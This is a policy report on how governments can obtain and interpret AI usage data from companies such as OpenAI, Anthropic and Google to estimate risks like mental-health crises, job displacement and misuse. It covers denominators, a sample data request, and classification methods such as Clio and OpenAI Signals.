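# Sharing AI usage data with decision-makers to estimate and forecast societal risks

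## What AI usage data is, who holds it and why decision-makers want it

AI usage data records which people and organisations use AI systems after release, how much they use them, for what, and what the systems do in response. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accumulate these records as they run their services. Legislatures, ministries, regulators, statistical agencies and central banks mostly do not have them, and some have started asking for them since 2025. A count or a share is usually enough to estimate how common a risky use is today, and a series of such figures may help to forecast how common it will become, so these bodies seldom need the conversations themselves.

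Mental health illustrates the difficulty. On 4 November 2025, a member of the UK parliament asked the Department of Health and Social Care how many children and how many adults were turning to AI for mental health support after failing to get it from public services. Ten days later, the department replied in *Mental Health Services* (2025) that "No such assessment has been made." In a second written answer in January, *Mental Health* (2026), the minister said the department had not estimated the number of mental health chatbots either.

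OpenAI had published some of the missing information eight days before the parliamentary question. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, the Australian Psychological Society applied those percentages to ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users and calculated totals of about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

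Even so, the ministry could not have answered the question from OpenAI's figures, which had no breakdown by country or age and counted people in acute crisis rather than everyone looking for support. A company also usually cannot tell from a conversation whether the user first tried the health service. Answering the question properly would require OpenAI and its competitors to count British users by age group, and the health service to provide data on who had sought its help. In the United States, the consumer protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), ordered seven chatbot companies in September 2025 to explain how they measure harm to children and teenagers. According to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*, the orders cover even basic figures such as daily and monthly user numbers and session length.

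Labour ministries face similar gaps in evidence. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) lists several, including how the mix of tasks within an occupation changes as workers adopt AI tools. In July 2026, US Senator Jim Banks raised nearly the same problem with American labour statistics, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). His bill would add questions to federal surveys and encourage employers to volunteer data on their AI adoption.

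The UK government has sought data from AI companies as well as employers. Its *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), the founding paper of a new research body, acknowledges that the leading AI companies "observe usage at scale", but says that any single platform's data give only a partial view. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to share insights about AI use in the UK economy, with a working group to develop the partnerships. The government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI) prospectus* includes model usage and deployment patterns among the private data the institute hopes to access.

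### What counts as usage data

Usage data is easily confused with other evidence about AI, such as model tests and incident reports. A model test, or evaluation, records how a system responds to prompts that testers chose. An incident report describes a case in which something went wrong. Stanford HAI, in *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), recommends that governments collect such reports systematically from developers and the businesses that build on their models. Incident reports can reveal a harm nobody had thought to look for, but they cannot show how common it is, since fifty reports of bad medical advice might come from a thousand consultations or a hundred million.

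Surveys reach people who never use AI and cover every product at once, which no company's records can do. A November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, cites a finding that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported asking a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. But respondents have to remember what they did and be willing to report it, and the finding doesn't cover what the chatbots replied. *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) reports the same worry from a Brussels workshop of economists, officials and campaigners, where the concern was that evidence on AI adoption relies on self-reports from individuals and firms, and that only AI providers can gather anything more reliable. The paper also notes that these providers profit from the belief that AI at work is inevitable, which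 is a reason to want the records and not just the companies' accounts of them.

Researchers without access to the usage records have built substitutes. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, published in June 2026, divides the estimated number of distinct visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites by population. The average share across the countries studied rose from roughly 18% in January 2025 to 28% a year later. This method misses AI that people reach through other software, which is how a good deal of business use happens. The University of Warwick's *UK's AI subscription surge* uses anonymised bank and card payments to estimate that one British adult in 20 pays for a personal AI subscription. It leaves out everyone on a free account. Neither web traffic nor card payments can show what people asked.

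*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides information about AI after its release into three kinds. *Safe beyond sale*, an earlier essay by Stein and Dunlop (2024), poses a plain question about each.

| Kind of information | Question | Example | Usual source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model integration and usage | Who uses AI? | Volume of requests from each industry | Companies that run models on their servers |
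| Application usage | How do they use it? | Share of requests that concern the screening of job applicants | Companies that offer AI products to users |
| Impacts and incidents | Which harms follow? | Near-misses, complaints, changes in employment | Companies, public bodies and the people affected |

Usage data belongs to the first two rows. Decision-makers ultimately care about the third, and Stein and colleagues argue that the value comes from linking the rows. In their recruitment example, suppose usage records showed that many employers screen applicants with the same few AI systems. A bias in one of those systems would then repeatedly turn away the same people across much of the labour market. A test of the system might detect the bias, and a rejected applicant might complain, but only the usage records would show how widely the bias could affect applicants.

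### Who sees what

A recruiter might paste an applicant's CV into a screening tool built on the model Mistral Large and ask for a score. The firm that sells the tool is the application provider. The French company Mistral developed the model, and Microsoft hosts it, meaning that Microsoft runs it on its own servers and charges for access.

The recruiter sees the score and knows what she did with it. The application provider receives the CV, knows which account it came from, and knows its purpose because it designed the product for that purpose. It passes the text to the host through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The host has to process the text to run the model, but its customer is the application provider, so it often doesn't know who the recruiter is. The host can count requests exactly, but it would have to analyse their content to work out what they are for.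 Stein and colleagues point out that application providers and users often expect privacy from the host, although hosts may still process the data anonymously for safety monitoring or commercial reasons. If another company hosts the model, the developer doesn't handle the request and learns only what its contract with the host allows. The applicant receives a rejection letter and may never find out that a model read his CV.

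These divisions disappear with ChatGPT, because OpenAI is its developer, host and application provider. This helps explain why OpenAI could produce its mental health estimates for that product. Business customers, however, expect their suppliers to keep their affairs confidential. A company may therefore know a great deal about students who use its free chatbot but be able to say very little about a hospital or a court that uses the same model under contract. Stein and Dunlop conclude that in most cases governments do not know whether courts and utility companies in their own countries use AI. This gap matters because a single error in these settings can be serious.

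Models with open weights leave a different gap. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's involvement. Many people who do so rent servers from a cloud company or buy access from one, in which case a host other than the developer receives the usage data. Firms and individuals can also run the model on their own machines. These hosts are small and scattered, so agreements with a few large companies would not cover them, and Stein and colleagues expect that collecting their data at scale would be difficult.

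### Why testing before release cannot show how often a harm occurs

Governments have so far focused mostly on testing models before release. The usual objection is that these tests miss things. Stanford HAI notes that models continue to surprise their developers after release, and Stein and Dunlop add that a system may behave differently when it is connected to a web browser or interacts with another AI system.

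Even perfect tests would have a more basic limit. A test measures how often a model responds badly to a given kind of prompt. How often the harm occurs in the world also depends on how many people send such prompts, how frequently, and in what circumstances, none of which is a property of the model. For example, the same model with the same failure rate could do almost no damage as a tool for tax lawyers but a lot as a companion for lonely teenagers.

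In practice, the conditional rate is also hard to carry over. When OpenAI ran its then-new GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated graders judged 91% of the responses compliant with the company's standards. OpenAI had selected the conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Applying the remaining 9% to the 1.2 million people a week mentioned above would therefore not give a meaningful estimate of how many of them receive noncompliant responses.

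### Exposure, prevalence and the denominator

Exposure is how many people or tasks come into contact with a possible source of harm, and how often. Prevalence is the share of users or conversations in which something occurs. The denominator is the total that a count is divided by.

Suppose a chatbot has 1 million users in a certain week, in a country of 5 million people, and they send it 40 million messages. Of these users, 20,000 ask about the right dose of a medicine, in 80,000 messages. Exposure is then 20,000 people, averaging four messages each. Prevalence is 2% of users, 0.2% of messages or 0.4% of the population. All three figures are correct, so a company that wanted to sound reassuring could pick the smallest. If the chatbot gets the dose wrong in 1% of its replies to these messages, it gives 800 wrong answers a week. The number of messages can only come from usage data, though realistic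 testing might provide the error rate.

If the chatbot grows to 3 million users while the share who ask about doses falls to 1%, prevalence among users halves. But exposure rises to 30,000 people and, at the same error rate, the number of wrong answers rises to 1,200.

OpenAI's figures vary widely depending on whether they count users or messages. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear among 0.07% of weekly users but in 0.01% of messages. The two figures for suicide also use different definitions, since the share of users (0.15%) counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages (0.05%) also includes implicit ones.

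Labour economists use "exposure" in another sense, to mean how far AI could in principle do or assist with the tasks in an occupation. By that measure, about 70% of UK workers are in exposed occupations, whether or not they have ever used AI. The UK government warns in its review that "exposure is not adoption", and usage data measures actual use.

### Usage is not impact

The most serious doubt about using this data to estimate risk is that even a perfect record of usage would not measure harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) describes a chain of five steps: someone develops a system, it spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could do damage, a first harm occurs, and wider consequences follow. In one of its cases, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The first harm occurs only if an employee falls for an email and the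 criminal gets into the company's systems, and the wider damage occurs only if he then finds a buyer for what he steals. Usage data stops at the third step, the writing of the emails, and training or security software can prevent the later steps.

Some labour market evidence supports this doubt. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, has told a government consultation that mere usage of AI tools may matter little for their effect on work. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. They found that 69% of firms use AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the US central bank, also found rapid adoption but small and somewhat mixed labour market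 effects.

The executives' answers are weaker evidence than they seem. Those who used AI regularly averaged only 1.5 hours a week, so counting adopters overstates the amount of use, which company records capture well. Danish research cited in a UK government review is harder to dismiss because it found no measurable effect on earnings or working hours, even among intensive daily users. However, that research dates from 2025, and according to the same review, the length of task that AI agents can complete in fields such as coding has been doubling about every seven months.

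A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal plans may well have had them before opening the app, and the reply may have led them to a crisis line. A count of such people therefore shows only how many the chatbot could have harmed or helped. How much more usage data can show depends on whether anyone can link it to outcomes, and later evidence on estimating and forecasting risks bears on that.

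## Choosing which data to ask for

AI companies record far more data than any government could use, so it helps to start from a specific decision. Suppose a health ministry is considering whether to keep its suicide crisis line open at night. It should first identify the quantity its decision depends on, such as the number of people who tell a chatbot about suicidal plans while the line is closed. It should then find out who has that information, which in this case is the chatbot companies, because the ministry's own call records don't include it. Finally, it should ask for the least detailed figure that would still let it decide. It might be enough for each company to report how many users in the country showed explicit signs of suicidal planning between midnight and 6 a.m. in an average week, with no breakdown by city.

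The ministry doesn't need the data if it would extend the hours whatever the answer. Coarse figures also reveal less about users and the company's business, so the company has fewer reasons to refuse.

A usage figure can be well defined and still lack the detail a decision-maker needs. According to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*, people in American "hospital deserts" sent ChatGPT more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week over four weeks in late 2025. OpenAI defined these areas as places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general medical or children's hospital. An official deciding where to put rural clinics would also need the number of ChatGPT users in those areas to tell whether people far from a hospital ask about their health more often than anyone else.

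Finding the company that holds the data can take some correspondence. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each of the seven chatbot companies 14 days to identify any question it could not fully answer and to name whoever had the missing information. Stein and colleagues expect governments to repeatedly request a data point, analyse it, judge whether it was useful, and ask a better question. This takes staff time, and a government that knows little about the industry will struggle to ask specific questions.

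### Nine data points to start from

Stein and colleagues list nine data points that governments could start with, most of them modelled on what other industries already report. Companies that host models can usually supply four. The simplest is the size of the user base together with inference volume, the amount of work a model does to answer requests. It shows which applications are growing and therefore where research is most needed, but it is coarse, and a survey may work just as well.

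Inference volume by sector could show that most hospitals or banks depend on the same supplier. Hosts could classify their customers using the industry codes that statistical agencies already assign to businesses. Inference volume by region would let economists compare the spread of AI with local economic outcomes. Both breakdowns are commercially sensitive because they would reveal gaps in the market to competitors.

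Hosts could also report downtime, the number of minutes a month that a model is unavailable. Britain's financial regulator already monitors this for payment services such as Visa. The figure may be unnecessary, since competition already gives hosts a reason to keep their models running. That argument seems weaker for hospitals, because their contracts with a host may compensate the hospital for an outage but not its patients.

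Application providers are better placed to report what a request is for, such as therapy or CV screening. Regulators could then concentrate on the most common uses, although this data too may reveal gaps in the market. Providers could also report how much their products use tools, for instance whether a model can browse the web. This gives some idea of how much the system could do on its own, but the choice of tools may be a trade secret. Anonymised chat logs offer the most detail and would help researchers study flattery, over-reliance and safeguard failures. They also raise the greatest privacy concerns, and if users have to agree to share their logs, the sample will not represent all users.

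The last two data points concern harm more directly. Incident reports can prevent a failure from recurring, but they take companies time to write, and it is hard to define what counts as an AI incident. Misuse statistics, such as declined requests and closed accounts, indicate the scale of misuse and how well safeguards work. Stein and colleagues warn that these statistics could also help attackers, and that a duty to report misuse gives companies a reason to detect less of it.

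Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has published figures on AI companion apps that are hard to compare across services. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* gives the number of user reports that four services received worldwide between July and September 2025 and confirmed as breaches of their terms. For self-harm, Character.AI confirmed 642 reports, Chai 28 and Nomi 2. Chub AI's terms did not specifically mention self-harm, so it had no comparable breaches to count. The other three totals have no denominator, such as the number of users, and Character.AI's may be the highest mainly because it is the largest of the four companies.

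### Matching data to risks

The table below pairs five risks with the usage data that would help most. "Active" means a person or account used the service during the period in question.

| Risk | Useful field | Denominator | How often | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job displacement | Work conversations by occupation and task, separating tasks the AI completes from tasks it helps with | All work conversations, plus the number of workers in the occupation | Quarterly | Whether employers cut jobs, hours or hiring |
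| Emotional reliance and self-harm | Users who show signs of crisis, and time spent by the heaviest users, by age band | Active users of the same age in the same country | Monthly | Whether the chatbot made matters better or worse |
| Fraud and cyber misuse | Accounts closed and requests refused, by type of misuse | All active accounts and all requests | Monthly, and at once for a new method | Misuse the company missed, and whether an attack succeeded |
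| Dependence of critical sectors on one model | Requests by sector and model, and minutes of downtime | All AI requests from the sector, across every host | Yearly, and after each major outage | Whether organisations could carry on without the model |
| Agents acting with little supervision | Actions that agents take without a person's approval, by tool (such as email or payments) | All actions by agents | Monthly | Whether the actions did harm, and whether anyone checked them later |

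How often a decision-maker needs a figure depends on how quickly it changes and how quickly anyone could respond. Employers usually take months to reorganise work, whereas a new method of fraud can spread within days. A single report also can't show whether a figure is rising or falling. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* explains that a notice under Australian law can require one report or a series.

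Averages can hide the heaviest users, who matter most for emotional reliance. The FTC therefore asked for the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of the minutes that users spend with a companion chatbot each day, separately for each age group. If the median for teenagers is ten minutes and the 95th percentile is four hours, the regulator can see that 5% of teenagers spend more than four hours a day with a chatbot, which an average of half an hour would not show.

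The denominator is hardest to find for dependence on a single model, because no company can see a whole sector's requests. A regulator would have to combine figures from every large host, and would still miss organisations that run open-weight models on their own machines. Company annual reports may fill part of the gap. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a project funded by the UK AI Security Institute to study society's resilience, collected and classified 24,189 passages that mention AI in such reports. These passages contain what companies chose or had to tell investors, and don't measure how much the companies use a model.

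Approval records can overstate how closely people supervise agents, because they count every action a user approves, even if the user clicks "approve" fifty times without reading. It would help to know how long people take to approve an action and how often they refuse. Stein and colleagues also want agents to carry identifiers, so that people know when they are dealing with an agent and which developer is accountable for it.

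### What companies already disclose

A decision-maker should check what is already public before asking for more. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation with members from industry, academia and civil society, has assessed this twice. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, defined four practices for companies that provide general-purpose models:

- **Share usage information**, for example by region, sector and use, including high-risk uses.
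- **Enable and share research on societal impact**, with indicators for labour, the environment and AI-generated content.
- **Report incidents and policy violations**, including what the company did about them.
- **Share user feedback**, including how the company responds to it.

The November 2024 baseline covers 12 organisations. None had created tools for sharing activity logs with trusted outsiders. Publication of usage statistics received a "low" rating, meaning that at most three organisations did it or that some did it partially. Between four and six organisations monitored for incidents and policy violations, but few published summaries of what they found.

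Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 providers. The providers, listed in Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), include Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report rates progress since 2025 separately for "practice leaders" and the other providers. Leaders made significant progress in sharing usage information, the only practice to earn that rating. For the other providers, the summary rates progress on usage information as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another, so it is unclear how far behind they are. On incidents and violations, the leaders made moderate progress and the others limited progress. Both groups made moderate progress on impact research and user feedback.

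According to the Partnership on AI, the public has more information than ever about AI usage and its potential effects on the labour market, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report AI-generated or uploaded child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. Some voluntarily disclose security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users and society. Providers have pointed to risks for entry-level workers, but have published no research on the risk of abuse among workers in their own supply chains. They report environmental effects in ways that are hard to compare.

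*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) was more pessimistic. The average company scored 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and the use of models after release was among the areas where companies disclosed least. The two assessments are compatible, since a few leaders can improve while the average falls. The index also added new indicators, including some on usage data, and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so part of the drop may reflect stricter criteria and a different set of companies.

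For most of the risks in the table above, published data would give a decision-maker some idea of the amount of use but little idea of the harm. The decision-maker would have to request the rest of the information specifically.

### A one-page request about health advice

Published figures on how many Americans use chatbots for health advice differ widely. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (KFF, 2026) reports that 32% of American adults said they had done so in the past year. *OpenAI suggests ChatGPT play doctor* (Bove, 2026) cites an OpenAI survey in which three in five Americans had recently used AI tools for health or healthcare queries. The questions differ, and the respondents may too: *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (Axios, 2026) describes the survey behind OpenAI's report as one of ChatGPT users, who would naturally give a higher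 figure than the general public.

OpenAI's usage records don't rely on people's memory, but the figures still depend on how "healthcare" is defined. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that, globally, more than 5% of messages are about healthcare, one in four weekly users asks about it each week, and more than 40 million people do so each day. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* misreported the last figure as a count of Americans. The "healthcare" category is also broad. It includes between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, so it counts someone comparing insurance plans as well as a parent asking how much paracetamol to give a baby.

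A national health regulator might have to decide whether chatbots must refer people who ask about doses of medicine to a pharmacist, a doctor or the national health line. It could apply such a rule to everyone, only to users under 18, or to nobody. To decide, it needs to know how many conversations about doses currently end without a referral, by users' age. Companies that offer chatbots to the public hold this information and would produce the figures with a classifier, an automated procedure that assigns each conversation to a category. The regulator might send each company the following page.

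> **Request for data: advice on doses of medicine**
>
> 1. **Purpose.** The regulator is deciding whether chatbots must refer people who ask about doses of medicine to a pharmacist, a doctor or the national health line.
> 2. **Product and period.** Include every free and paid version available to the public in this country, for each month from September to November 2026. Leave out accounts that employers pay for.
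> 3. **Definitions.** A *user* is a person in this country who sent at least one message that month. If the company can count only accounts, it should say so. A *health conversation* is one in which the user asks about a real person's symptoms, diagnosis, test results or treatment. Insurance, bills, coursework and fiction do not count. A *dose conversation* is a health conversation in which the user asks how much of a medicine to take or give, how often, or together with what. A *referral* is any reply that advises the user to contact a pharmacist, a doctor or the health line.
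> 4. **Age bands.** Use under 13, 13–17, 18–24, 25 and over, and unknown. State whether ages are reported by users or estimated.
> 5. **Figures.** For each month and age band, give the number of users, users with a health conversation, users with a dose conversation, dose conversations, and dose conversations with a referral. Write "under 20" for any figure based on fewer than 20 users.
> 6. **Error rates.** Randomly select 1,000 conversations that the classifier labelled dose conversations and 1,000 that it labelled other health conversations. Two trained reviewers at the company should read each one without seeing the label. Report how many in each thousand they judged to be dose conversations, and how often they disagreed with the classifier about referrals.
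> 7. **Use.** The regulator will publish only national totals and will delete each company's figures after two years. It will test the accuracy of the chatbots' answers itself. Please reply within 45 days.

The reply would consist of 75 numbers (five figures for each of five age bands in each of three months) and the results of the error check. The row for users aged 13 to 17 in November might show 500,000 users, of whom 90,000 had a health conversation and 12,000 had a dose conversation. It might also show that those 12,000 users had 16,000 dose conversations, 9,600 of which included a referral. The regulator would then know that 6,400 of the dose conversations, or 40%, did not include a referral.

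Before sending the letter, the regulator should write down what it will do with each possible answer. For example, it might decide to consult on a rule for under-18s if more than 5,000 of their conversations about doses each month lack a referral, and otherwise to ask again in a year. The letter should probably leave out this threshold, since a company that knew it would have a reason to undercount. Counting conversations rather than users also avoids counting people twice if they use two chatbots and the regulator adds up several companies' figures.

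The request asks for the results of a check, and not simply for an "error rate", because companies may not supply error rates and the rates can mislead. In Australia, eSafety asked for the error rate of each safety tool, defined as the percentage of all predictions that were incorrect. Chub AI said it did not have the figures. Nomi no longer recorded some of them and did not know the others. Chai answered "high", "medium" or "low", and Character.AI said that its methods did not translate into such a metric, although they included other measures of accuracy. Even four complete answers might have misled eSafety. If two conversations in a thousand concern doses, a classifier that flags nothing has an error rate of only 0.2%. With the reviewers' counts, the regulator can estimate both false alarms and missed cases and correct the totals. The corrected totals would still omit any dose conversation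 that the classifier had not recognised as being about health.

The figures would not measure the quality of the advice. Users' opinions are a poor substitute. Yam (2026) reports in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, but someone told the wrong dose could easily find it helpful too. The regulator therefore plans to test the answers separately.

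A vaguer letter might read: "Please describe how your product handles health advice, and provide any relevant data on its use and its negative impacts." A company could answer truthfully with the three global figures that OpenAI has already published and a few pages about its safety team. The regulator would learn nothing about its own country or about children, and could not add up the answers from different companies.

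The FTC's order contains requests of both kinds. Its questions about monthly users and minutes of use should produce figures that staff can compare, although it leaves each company to define a "chat session". It also requires "statistics, data, and metrics" on how common sexually themed replies are, but does not define "sexually themed", so each of the seven companies could use a different definition. Another request requires companies to describe in detail all their monitoring for negative impacts after release. The answers will not provide a prevalence figure, but they can show what a company measures, which a regulator needs to know before it can write a precise request. They can also show whether a safeguard exists. eSafety learned from similar questions that three of the four companion services did not direct users to help when their prompts mentioned self-harm.

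## How conversations become statistics, and what companies publish

A company can fulfill a request like the one about doses of medicine only if it can find the relevant conversations among millions. It can have a language model sort each message into categories that researchers defined in advance. Or it can have the model write a free-form answer to a question about each conversation, and then group similar answers.

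An invented conversation can illustrate both methods. Maya, who manages a café, asks a chatbot to rewrite a notice telling her staff that Sunday shifts will end in November. Then she writes "Make it friendlier". Finally, she asks how much notice the law requires. The chatbot gives a general answer and suggests that she check her employees' contracts.

### Sorting messages into fixed categories

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), written by OpenAI economists with academics, sorts messages into fixed categories. OpenAI now also uses fixed categories for Signals, a series of public datasets. It classifies each message separately, so Maya's conversation counts as three items.

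OpenAI first draws a random sample from accounts that individuals manage themselves. The latest release, *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026), covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans from July 2024 to September 2026. It excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When it launched the series in February, OpenAI (2026) said it also excluded users with a declared age under 18 and those who had opted out of having their data used for training. According to Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026), the documentation for the latest release lists a sample of 1,000,000 messages a month. The first release used 100,000.

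Software then strips out identifying details, and a language model answers the same questions about every sampled message, with the earlier messages as context. OpenAI printed the full wording of these questions in the first release. For Maya's second and third messages, the answers would probably be:

| Question | "Make it friendlier" | Her question about notice |
|---|---|---|
| Is it part of work? | Yes | Yes |
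| Is she asking, doing or expressing? | Doing | Asking |
| Which topic is it? | Editing provided text, reported as "Writing" | Specific information, reported as "Seeking information" |
| Which work activity is it? | Edit written materials or documents | Research laws, precedents, or other legal data |

Maya's conversation could therefore count toward writing or seeking information, depending on which message the sample includes. These chance differences average out over a million messages, but the figures describe individual messages and give little information about whole conversations.

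OpenAI next corrects for days that its logs cover unevenly. If 10% of a month's messages went out on a certain day but only 8% of the sample comes from that day, each of those messages counts as 1.25. The published share is then a simple fraction:

share of writing = weighted number of writing messages ÷ weighted number of all messages

Before publication OpenAI adds a little random noise to protect users, and rounds the shares to three decimal places.

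It is easy to read these files the wrong way round. The first release gave the share of writing messages that came from each age group, but a ministry planning services for older people would want the share of older people's messages that concern writing. It can calculate this with Bayes' rule:

P(writing | 65+) = P(65+ | writing) × P(writing) ÷ P(65+)

In September 2026, 21.4% of ChatGPT messages were for writing, and people aged 65 and over sent 2.7% of all messages. If they sent 4% of the writing messages, the rule gives 0.04 × 0.214 ÷ 0.027, so about 32% of their messages would be for writing. That is well above the 21.4% average, even though younger people would have sent 96% of the writing messages.

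The files also contain shares and rankings but no totals. Rijo reports that writing fell from 34.1% of messages in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026. If the total number of messages grew by more than about 59% over that period, people sent more writing requests at the end than at the beginning. The category that includes programming fell proportionally more, from 13.5% to 4.6%, but the data exclude Codex. A programmer who moves from ChatGPT to Codex therefore disappears from the data, although she may be using AI more than before.

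### Grouping similar answers

Fixed categories can only count what somebody thought to list. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find uses nobody had anticipated, and which it now calls Anthropic Insights. It works on whole conversations, in five steps:

1. Claude, Anthropic's model, reads a sample of conversations and answers the same questions about each. Anthropic calls such a question a facet. If the facet is "What task is the user working on?", the answer for Maya might be "rewriting a notice to café staff about the end of Sunday shifts". Ordinary code handles simpler facets, such as the number of messages she sent.
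2. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, so Maya's answer lies close to one about announcing new office hours and far from one about lasagne.
3. An algorithm called k-means divides the embeddings into k groups, or clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns every answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats this until the groups settle. This makes the squared distances between answers and their centres small.
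4. Claude writes a name and description for each cluster, for example "Draft and revise announcements to employees". It also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, where this one might belong under "Write business communications".
5. The system drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and reports the rest with their sizes.

Tamkin and colleagues used the system to uncover a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, though each conversation might have looked harmless by itself. They also found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to discuss elder care, a subject that a list of categories written in California could easily have omitted.

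Clusters are much less useful for measuring how common something is. The system puts each conversation in a single cluster, so Maya's legal question in the example above would not be counted. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai span several topics. Small differences in how Claude words its answers can also split one topic across several clusters, and two runs on the same data produce different clusters. If "announcements to employees" grew from 2% of conversations in one run to 3% in the next, the change might come entirely from where the algorithm drew the cluster's boundary.

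Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for measuring prevalence, and clusters for finding out what each category contains. Its system can do both, because a facet can also be a multiple-choice question whose answers the system counts. A regulator interested in legal advice could first ask for clusters, which might show that people ask about work shifts, evictions and parking fines. It could then write a fixed question covering the kinds of advice it cares about and ask for a count every quarter.

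Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole procedure on artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy. When Anthropic staff checked the clusters by hand, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description. These are good results, but artificial conversations are probably tidier than Maya's, which moves from editing into law. The tests also covered only facets about a conversation's topic. Anthropic warns against citing the accuracy figures to support clusters about the model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, which the original study did not validate. Those facets matter most for many of the risks a government would want to estimate.

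### From conversations to occupations

Economists want to compare AI use with wages and employment, so companies sort conversations into the categories used in official statistics. Most use O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes what people do in each occupation. It lists tasks specific to each occupation and broader "intermediate work activities" that many occupations share.

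OpenAI uses the broader activities. For its first release, the model had to choose the best match from 332 of them or answer that none applied. "Edit written materials or documents" is part of many jobs, so it can be assigned without inferring that Maya runs a café. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) presents data for 165 activities in nearly 100 countries.

Messages unrelated to work also get O\*NET labels, though. In one of the examples OpenAI gave its classifier, the correct label for the message "french revolution causes" is the activity for researching historical or social issues. A student revising for an exam would get the same label as a historian. OpenAI published one file of activities for all American messages and another for work-related messages only, and a labour ministry should use the second.

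*Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google combines the two methods above to classify work conversations by individual occupation and task. A classifier first separates work conversations from the rest. Gemini, Google's model, summarises each conversation, software clusters the summaries, and Gemini then matches each work cluster to an occupation and a task in O\*NET. For conversations outside work, the procedure uses the categories of the American Time Use Survey, in which people record how they spend their day.

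Matching whole clusters reduces the amount of personal text that later steps handle, but it can obscure who is doing which task. If Maya's notice is grouped with thousands of similar notices from large firms, Google's procedure may record it as a human resources specialist's work. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that very detailed occupational findings are less certain than findings about major occupational groups.

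The tasks people use AI for can differ widely from their occupations. For the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Part of the gap may exist because managers were more willing to answer the survey. Anthropic attributes it to managers using Claude for other kinds of work, which is plausible, since a manager who asks for a spreadsheet formula looks like an analyst in the usage data. Either way, a table of "AI use by occupation" usually shows which occupations' tasks people bring to AI rather than who the users are.

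### What the main releases cover

Microsoft has studied its Copilot chatbot in a similar way. In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues classified every conversation twice, once by what the user was trying to do and once by what the AI did. If someone asks how to fix a printer, the user's activity is operating office equipment, while the AI's is closer to training the user. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap. The distinction is useful for labour questions because the user's goal alone doesn't show whether the AI helped with a task or did it for them. A second Microsoft study, *It's About Time* (2025), examined how topics vary by device and time of day.

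| | Anthropic Economic Index, June 2026 | OpenAI Signals v3.0, October 2026 | Google ATLAS v1.0, July 2026 | Microsoft Copilot studies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sample** | Some conversations from every day, and a linked survey of about 9,700 users | 1,000,000 messages a month | 14,653,926 interactions | 200,000 conversations in the first study, 37.5 million in the second |
| **Period** | Spring 2026 | July 2024 to September 2026 | 6 to 19 April 2026 | January to September 2024; January to September 2025 |
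| **Products** | Claude chat, Cowork and Claude Code, and API requests sent directly to Anthropic | ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search, unpaid Gemini API | Copilot for consumers |
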